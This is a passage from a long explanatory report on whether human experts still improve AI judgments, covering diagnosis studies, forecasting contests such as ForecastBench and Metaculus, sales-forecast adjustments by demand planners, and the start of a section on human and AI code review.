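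A doctor can therefore be essential for collecting the facts even if her diagnosis adds nothing to the model's. A hospital that used the model's diagnosis instead of hers would still need someone to take the history and examine the patient, though perhaps not someone with the same training. Brodeur and colleagues expect tools that record consultations to capture more of what text leaves out.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on a field study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians saw patients as usual, but some clinicians also had an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study shows that the model helped the clinicians, but it can't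 show how the model would have done without them, because the model relied on the notes they wrote when they saw patients.

### Specialists, generalists and trainees

If the model's strength is reading the file well, a specialist might still have an advantage in her own field. The skin-disease study is a partial test of this. Of its 46 doctors, 43 had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since. CORA still did better than the doctors on written dermatology questions, but dermatologists diagnose largely by looking, which written questions give them little chance to do.

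Years of experience had no significant effect on scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which included 39 doctors still in training and 31 senior ones. In one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, graders gave perfect marks for written reasoning to 22% of the trainees' answers, 35% of the senior doctors' and 98% of o1-preview's.

Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which less experienced doctors gained the most from a reliable AI. That finding supports giving trainees the tool, but it isn't enough to decide whose judgment a hospital should add to the model's. A trainee may gain a lot because she had more mistakes to correct, while a specialist who gains little may still be the only person to notice that the model has named the wrong disease. To decide that, the hospital would need to compare their separate answers on the cases that a current model gets wrong.

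## Forecasters, subject experts and AI on world events

Forecasts about world events can be checked against what happened, such as whether a government fell by the end of the year, whereas researchers who study diagnosis often have to use other doctors' opinions as the reference answer. People and AI models can also record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

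An "expert forecaster" can be someone who knows the subject, such as a diplomat who has worked on Iran for 20 years, or someone who is good at turning evidence into probabilities across many subjects. Anyone who wants to improve an AI's forecast has to decide which kind of expert to ask.

### Knowing a subject and forecasting it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did barely better than chance, and that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, were more accurate than the experts. The experts who did best drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, while those who explained everything with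 one big theory did worst.

Tetlock then looked for people who were good at forecasting. His team entered a contest that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, and picked out the most accurate 2% of its own volunteers. These superforecasters were mostly generalists.

In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts were given the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The two groups tied on overall accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Even on questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

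Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

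The experts did better on AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

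The experts may have done better on AI because experts are optimistic about how fast their own fields will move, and AI did move fast, rather than because they knew something the generalists didn't. On climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

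### What a Brier score measures

The Brier score is the usual way to score probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both scores are very poor, but the experts' is better by 0.119. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.001 and the experts 0.007, a lead of less than 0.01 for the superforecasters.

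The experts therefore had the better forecast if the real probability in 2022 was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. We can't tell from one outcome whether it was. This is why forecasting contests need many questions, and why small differences in average score are often due to chance.

### AI models catch up with a 2024 score

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasting from the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the rest from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events.

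In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce a final probability. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

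The p-value for the difference in accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was around 0.15. The test therefore couldn't rule out equal accuracy, but it didn't establish it either. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

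Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. It said the institute was comparing improving AI models with forecasts from July 2024, made by people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and teams of them do better than individuals. Good Judgment also criticized the institute's questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, as unlike the ones its clients ask.

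Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest here, but the objection seems right. The benchmark supports the claim that AI systems have matched the 2024 score of superforecasters working alone. It doesn't show how AI would compare with a team that can argue over the question for a few days.

### When everyone has already seen the price

ForecastBench's market questions include a recent market price, so a forecaster who copies that price gets credit for what the traders knew. Good Judgment pointed to an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

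*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much of the scores could be explained by copying the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' forecasts were slightly worse than the price they were given.

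Most outside entries did no better. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no higher than a copier. In a stricter test of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did clearly better, after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This test was stricter because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the questions.

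Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.083) than the market (0.100). They had also seen a market price, so this is some evidence that they could add information to it. Cassi seems able to do so as well. But the two answered different sets of questions, so these data can't show whether they make the same corrections to the market. If they do, adding the superforecasters' forecasts to Cassi's would improve accuracy little.

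Combining a market's forecast with a less accurate one can also improve it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of Good Judgment's objections. Its professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer the same new questions as AI forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots never saw. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their scores on other questions, to avoid picking bots that had been lucky on the shared ones.

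It combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and scored the bots against the professionals with the formula

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
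|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is like giving a 49% chance to an event that happens when the professionals gave it 60%. The bots' score of −0.26 is like giving the same event 59.8%.

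The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true gap could favour either the bots or the professionals by several points. The bots did not improve steadily before 2026. They did worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, then nearly closed the gap by the following spring.

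Although the teams nearly tied in the summer contest, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The gap between the teams was probably smaller because pooling added little to the professionals' forecasts. They could read one another's forecasts before settling on their own, so each had already taken in much of what the others knew. The bots worked separately and had more to gain from pooling. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two.

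The individual rankings also add up points over all questions, which puts bots that leave some unanswered at a disadvantage. One spring bot averaged 23.2 points, about the same as the fifth-placed professional, but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In August 2026, AI held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

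### Averaging an investor with a model

None of these contests shows whether the people would have improved the AI's forecast. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this with 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money, language models and people predicted which would raise the most. Both used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

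The human forecasters included 346 managers, who each compared a few pairs of projects, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30. Each score is the correlation between the predicted ranking and the final one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the weakest investor 0.04.

Combining the best investor with Gemini gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Combining Gemini with a second model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but the improvement was not significant.

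A little arithmetic suggests why the investor didn't help. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome, and c with each other, then their equal-weight average has a correlation with the outcome of about

(a + b) / √(2(1 + c)).

With a at 0.74 and b at 0.45, the reported 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, which matches the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for agreement between the investors and the leading models. The average would have beaten Gemini only if c had been below about 0.29. It fell short because the investor was much less accurate than the model and had mostly noticed the same things.

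Better weights would have avoided the loss but produced no meaningful gain. The weighting rule for two estimates gives the investor about 5% of the weight, which would have left the correlation at 0.74. GPT-5 Mini agreed with Gemini even more closely than the investor did, but it was nearly as accurate as Gemini, so averaging the two models equally could still help.

The comparison involved three investors and 30 projects, and the best investor was identified only after the results came in. None of the three had additional information about the projects. An investor who had met the founders or used the product might have had good reasons to rank the projects differently from Gemini.

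The correlation may also be the wrong measure for an investor, who needs to find the few big winners. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers mostly misjudged the mediocre projects, where mistakes cost an investor little.

### Weaker experts who improved the answer

An earlier study of neuroscientists found the opposite. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a research abstract, one with the real result and one with a plausible false one, and asks which is real. Language models chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 63% for 171 human experts.

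In a follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues found that combining human and model judgments improved on the models alone, even though the humans were less accurate than the models.

People and models found different questions hard, so they often made mistakes on different ones. The method combined their answers using logistic regression, which learns from past questions how much weight to give each party's confidence and then adds up the weighted evidence.

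Suppose a model gives 60% to version A and an expert gives 80% to version B. The model's odds are 1.5 to 1 for A, and the expert's are 4 to 1 for B. If both are well calibrated (right as often as their confidence implies) and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are about 2.7 to 1 for B, or 73%. The expert changes the answer only when she is more confident than the model. If the model instead gives 95% to A and she gives 60% to B, the combined probability of A is still 93%.

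The investor's ranking, by contrast, counted as much as Gemini's on every project, including those where he was guessing. If an expert has nothing to add, a regression fitted to enough past questions will give her forecasts almost no weight, while an equal average will still count them as much as the model's.

The neuroscience study used models from around 2023. A current model may identify the real result on many of the questions where the experts used to help.

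### Another model can also supply the difference

AI developers also look for models that make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. The hardest to replace was xAI's Grok 4, even though it ranked only third by itself. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two usually gave similar forecasts and either could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so these differences are only rough estimates.

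Aitchison and colleagues explain the result with an identity from the 1990s:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

If two forecasts give an event probabilities of 90% and 50% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from their average of 70%, a squared distance of 0.04. Subtracting this from 0.13 gives 0.09, the squared error of the average forecast.

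Whenever forecasts differ, their average is therefore more accurate than the typical forecast, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one, which in this example had an error of only 0.01.

A fair model baseline for a forecasting question in 2026 is therefore a small team of different models. This is harder for people to beat than a single model, because a second AI company's model can now provide some of the variety that a human forecaster used to add. Larger teams can do worse, however. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26.

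### Letting people settle the disagreements

An organisation could let people settle disagreements with the AI instead of averaging the answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied one such rule for yes-or-no questions. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. On six datasets, including one with ForecastBench questions, the rule beat a majority vote of three people and needed fewer people. It was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

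Suppose, as in the earlier example about doctors, that the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, the two people correctly overrule the AI in 8.5% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 9.8%, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 79%. The two doctors did better because they never named the same wrong disease, whereas two people who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer.

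Ordinary members of the public answered the ForecastBench questions, so this result isn't evidence against superforecasters. But it means an organisation can't rely on giving people the deciding vote in forecasting just because that works well for diagnosis.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave people even more freedom. In a pilot study with students and other adults in California, 42 people could consult a language model before forecasting the outcomes of live betting markets. The scores here are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

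| Forecaster | Number | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who beat the AI, and finds that they scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other points of view. But the study grouped people afterwards, based on how they had worked. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. Ming also writes that the nine matched or exceeded the market, although their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. Some people may well have a talent for working with a model, but to test this,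 a study would need to identify them before they forecast.

### What the professionals might add to the bots

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 test that combines professional forecasters' predictions with those of the best bots, but Metaculus's scores allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The near parity between the two groups is favourable, because two equally accurate forecasters each add information the other lacks unless they make exactly the same errors.

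Suppose the bots give one event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 80%, while for a second event the bots give 80% and the professionals 60%. If both events happen, the two teams score equally well overall. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% for each event. Under Metaculus's formula, this combined forecast beats the bots by 15.4 points on the first event and loses to them by 13.4 on the second, an average gain of one point per event.

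Under the scoring formula, a blend of the bots' and professionals' forecasts always does at least as well as the midpoint between the two teams' scores. In the summer contest, the blend would therefore have beaten the bots by at least 0.13 points. The spring results allow a better estimate, because their confidence interval implies that the teams' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points. At that level of disagreement, the blend would have beaten the bots by roughly one point per question and finished about level with the professionals.

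A one-point gain is the difference between giving 60% and 60.6% to an event that happens. Achieving it would have taken ten professionals, with up to three days for each question. A hedge fund that bets on thousands of events might pay for that. A minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would probably make the same choice at either probability, so the gain would have almost no value for her decision.

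In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The professionals could still have been far ahead on a few questions without the average showing it. Combining the two teams' forecasts would help more if someone could tell in advance which team would do better on each question. The type of question may help predict this, since the bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, but the samples are small.

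Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The estimate for Metaculus's professionals is consistent with that position, but a client would want to know how many points the superforecasters add.

There is even less evidence about subject experts. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists experts' probabilities for six political events beside those of Metaculus users and three AI systems. It also includes a version of the experts' forecasts corrected for their pessimism. Once the events resolve, anyone can check whether the experts improve on the AI. But six events are too few to show a small gain, and the forecasters didn't all have the same news. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer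 until 27 July.

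## Planners who adjust a computer's sales forecast

A contest about world events may have only a hundred or so questions, which is often too few to show whether people improve on a model. A company that sells hundreds of products can test this on each one every month. Its software forecasts each product's sales, and employees called demand planners can change the forecast. The company can later compare both forecasts with actual sales.

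For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers but less accurate at the retailer.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the software based its forecasts only on each product's past sales. Staff from forecasting, sales, marketing and production then met to review these forecasts in light of promotions, weather and news about customers. The manufacturers changed about 70% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed about 10% of its weekly ones.

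The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases. The no-change forecast repeats the last period's sales.

| Forecasts the planners changed | Number | No-change forecast | Software | Planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
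| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that the manufacturers' overall gain was 3.6 percentage points, and say it would have been over 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. The larger figure seems to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged across all the forecasts the planners changed, it comes to about nine points, still much better than 3.6.

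### Why cuts did better than increases

Part of the difference comes from how the study measured errors. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can be off by any amount. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, and sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. Its error will be 100% or 33%, an average of 67%. A planner with no extra information who cuts the forecast to 80 averages an error of 53%, while one who raises it to 120 averages 80%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) warn in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments to sales forecasts.

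The manufacturers' typical increase helped slightly. The median error on the forecasts they raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases must have pushed up the average error. The median error on the forecasts they lowered fell further, from 20.7% to 15.7%.

Planners also moved the forecast in the right direction more often when they cut it than when they raised it, a comparison that doesn't depend on percentages. At the manufacturers, the larger half of cuts went the right way 79% of the time and the smaller half 63%. For increases, the figures were 74% and 55%, so small increases were only a little better than chance.

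Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the bad increases. A planner who has to guess the effect of a promotion hears about it from the colleagues who designed it. When planners raised a forecast in the period after a wrong-way adjustment, 43% of those increases also went the wrong way. This counts against another possible explanation, that the promotions worked but a month late.

### News, noise and poor software

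Like the observer in Meehl's broken-leg example, a planner can help when she has information the model lacks, such as news of a promotion next month or of a customer who has just left. Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments are more often right than small ones because they take some nerve. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain herself if she is wrong, so she probably has a good reason.

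Planners make small adjustments without such a reason. Fildes and Goodwin thought some looked like a "calling card" to show that the planner was still doing her job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts, then accept more of the later ones as they get tired. Planners also explained every movement in the sales graph, including the random ones.

Some of the planners' success may have come from the software being poor, rather than from news or luck. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they improved greatly on the software, but repeating last week's sales would have done even better. At the companies studied, the most helpful adjustments followed the latest movement in sales. The 2006 paper suggests that the event behind such an adjustment had often already begun to affect sales. If so, better software might have picked up at least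 part of the planners' information from the sales record.

### Forecast value added

Companies can check whether planners' adjustments improve a forecast by measuring forecast value added. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines this as the change in a performance measure that a company can attribute to one step or person in its forecasting process. The company scores each step against the one before it and against a naive forecast, such as no change. Gilliland compares the naive forecast to the placebo in a drug trial.

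In an invented example, a planner raises the soap forecast because it looks a bit low, cuts the juice forecast because a customer has left, and doubles the crisps forecast because of a promotion.

| Product | Last month's sales | Software | Planner | Actual sales | No-change error | Software error | Planner error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 96 | 104 | 110 | 102 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Juice | 200 | 190 | 120 | 130 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
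| Crisps | 80 | 90 | 180 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | | | | | 116 | 92 | 78 |

The software's value added is 24 units (116 − 92), and the planner's is 14 (92 − 78). All of her gain comes from the juice forecast. If she had left the other two alone, the total error would have been 42.

The planner knew something useful despite her negative score. She was right that crisps would sell better than the software expected, but she overestimated by how much. If she had raised the forecast only half as much, to 135, she would have halved the software's error. A company that wants to know whether her judgment contains useful information should therefore also test smaller versions of her adjustments.

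Gilliland describes how some companies have used the measure. At Newell Rubbermaid, the software improved on the naive forecast by five points, but manual changes then erased two of those points. Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", which reduced frivolous changes.

### Rules for trimming the adjustments

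The 2006 paper tested several ways to correct the planners' changes, using later forecasts that had not been used to design the corrections. One was Blattberg and Hoch's equal-weight rule, which averages the software's forecast with the planner's. Because these planners had already seen the software's forecast, averaging halves their change. Another used a regression on past forecasts to set the weights for the software's forecast and the adjustment, with separate weights for increases and cuts. A third cancelled the smaller half of the changes.

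| Average error on later forecasts | Software | Planners | Changes halved | Changes reweighted | Smaller half cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 45.1% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% | 47.3% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

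Reweighting worked best overall. Halving the planners' changes improved increases, which were often too big, but made cuts worse, because they were more often too small. Cancelling small changes mostly reduced accuracy. A company might still ban them to save time, but it shouldn't expect much more accuracy, because large increases did the worst damage.

When the manufacturers' planners raised the software's forecasts, even the reweighted forecasts had a slightly higher average error than the software's own. Their median error was lower, at 18.9% against 21.0%, so the increases contained a little useful information.

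Later work also supports correcting planners' adjustments after they are made. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that a procedure to remove bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine learned the bias in people's adjustments and corrected it. This beat other ways of combining human judgment with the machine in the laboratory and in most field tests. An MIT thesis by Baker instead uses machine learning to flag adjustments that are unlikely to help.

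The 2025 reanalysis also casts doubt on the usual case for planners. It found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, and it found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond more to irrelevant or less useful cues. Results varied widely across the datasets, though. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a range of 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently for the share of products that improved.

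### Adjusting a better forecast

Planners have less to correct when the software is good. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a large European grocery retailer that used machine learning. Across 30 million forecasts, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, according to a summary by the researchers' university, *Trust the machine!* Planners' optimism was again part of the reason.

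*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a 2013 study in which planners' adjustments improved forecasts for promotions, particularly when the software didn't account for the promotions. If the software already includes a promotion, a planner who adds her own allowance may count its effect twice. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study in which planners given promotional forecasts often misread the information and adjusted too much. But they also describe an experiment in which forecasts that fully included the promotion almost eliminated people's bias and cut their random error by 20%.

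The time available may matter too. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a retail field experiment, found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to improve short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

### When accuracy isn't the aim

Another reason the retailer's increases were so inaccurate is that its planners were often working out how much stock to hold, although they called the result a forecast. If the software predicted sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 so that the shelves wouldn't run empty. Ordering 550 can be sensible even if 500 is the better forecast, because an empty shelf may cost more than a few leftover items.

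Telling planners what to forecast may not be enough to stop a company's targets for keeping products in stock from affecting their forecasts. Fahimnia and colleagues ran an experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. During promotions, people tended to forecast too much if the target was high. Earlier experiments had found that such targets affected forecasts even when people were told to ignore them and rewarded for accuracy.

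Planners also adjust forecasts for reasons that have less to do with customers. Baker found that they often change forecasts to match the company's financial hopes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that managers at a British healthcare company adjusted forecasts to satisfy colleagues who liked smooth-looking lines. A company that records only the final forecast can't tell these changes from mistakes about demand.

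### Giving the model the news

Language models can read an email about a lost customer, which older forecasting software could not do. *Context is Key* (2024) presents 71 forecasting tasks that require written information as well as past numbers. Simply prompting a language model worked surprisingly well on them.

Language models can now make some of the planners' usual adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at the travel company Trip.com on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. A general-purpose forecasting model missed the fall in sales during the Spring Festival, with an average error of 263% over the holiday. The agent looked up sales from the previous year's festival and revised the forecast, which reduced the error to 33%. An older method that knew the holiday dates had an error of 156%. A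 planner could have made the same correction with only a calendar and the sales record, which any company can also give a model.

People may still notice things that a model misses in the same data. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a stock-ordering game in a classroom experiment. A standard formula and a language model together scored 0.482 on a scale based on profit. People who saw the recommendation from this combined system and made the final decision scored 0.534, partly because they stepped in when the model failed to notice that an order had been lost. The model had the same delivery history, however, so a stronger one might remove this advantage. When people could only give the model general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than the system's score without people.

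The Chinese retailer JD.com has gone further and made planners' knowledge an input to its forecasting model. In the system described in *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), staff can describe a sales campaign or a local habit in ordinary language. The model learns from past sales how much such descriptions should change a forecast, so a planner's optimism about the size of a promotion should do less harm.

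JD tested the system on 200,000 products between January and September 2026. Its daily forecasts for regional warehouses were 19.4% more accurate than those of the company's older deep-learning model. Without the written information, they were 18.0% more accurate, so the written information raised accuracy by only about 1.2%. It may have added little because the model already had campaign schedules, weather forecasts and similar data in other forms.

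Neither JD nor Trip.com compared its system with planners who had the same news. But a planner whose advantage is knowing about a holiday or a scheduled promotion seems unlikely to keep it. She can still supply that news, even if she no longer adjusts the forecast herself. In a large field experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting people adjust the forecast's inputs raised profits by an average of 4.92% over automation alone.

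Some information never reaches the model. JD's sales records contain sudden peaks from one-off bulk orders that campaigns, weather and web traffic don't predict. A planner who has spoken to the buyer could know about such an order before it appears in the data.

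## Expert review of code and research written by AI

A company can check a planner's changes to a forecast against actual sales within weeks, but a software project has no comparable figure for judging a change to its code. Developers write automated tests, which run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. But code can pass every test and still contain a bug or be hard to maintain, so many projects also have a person review each change. AI agents now write a lot of code, and other AI models can review it, so a human reviewer adds value only by catching problems that the tests and the AI reviewer both miss, or by approving good code that they wrongly reject.

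### Experience and the flaws that reviewers find

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. It had seven known flaws of three common types, including one that lets an attacker insert commands into a site's database. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between developers may have been how readily they reported a flaw rather than how well they could tell bad code from good.

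Years of experience may be too broad a measure of expertise. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 security flaws found after release. Files were less likely to contain a flaw if their reviewers had worked on earlier reviews that fixed one. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a flaw, even after allowing for file size. Developers may assign more reviewers to code they already consider risky, so this isn't good evidence that extra reviewers do harm.

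Some flaws are also much easier to see than others. In an online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check a user's input properly. They did much better when the code made it obvious how an attacker could exploit the mistake. Without that clue, many missed it even after being prompted. Their results also depended on how often they reviewed code and whether they thought about security when writing their own.

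Little evidence shows how a reviewer's experience matters when the reviewer works with an AI. Experience may matter more in the person who asks an agent for the code, who is usually the first to check it. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) warns projects to expect more review work and slower decisions when less experienced developers submit AI-written code. The study measured experience by contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a veteran who had worked mostly elsewhere would have counted as a novice.

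### People and a model looking for planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that compared people, a model and the two together. Researchers at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To get known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs would be hard for a model to find.

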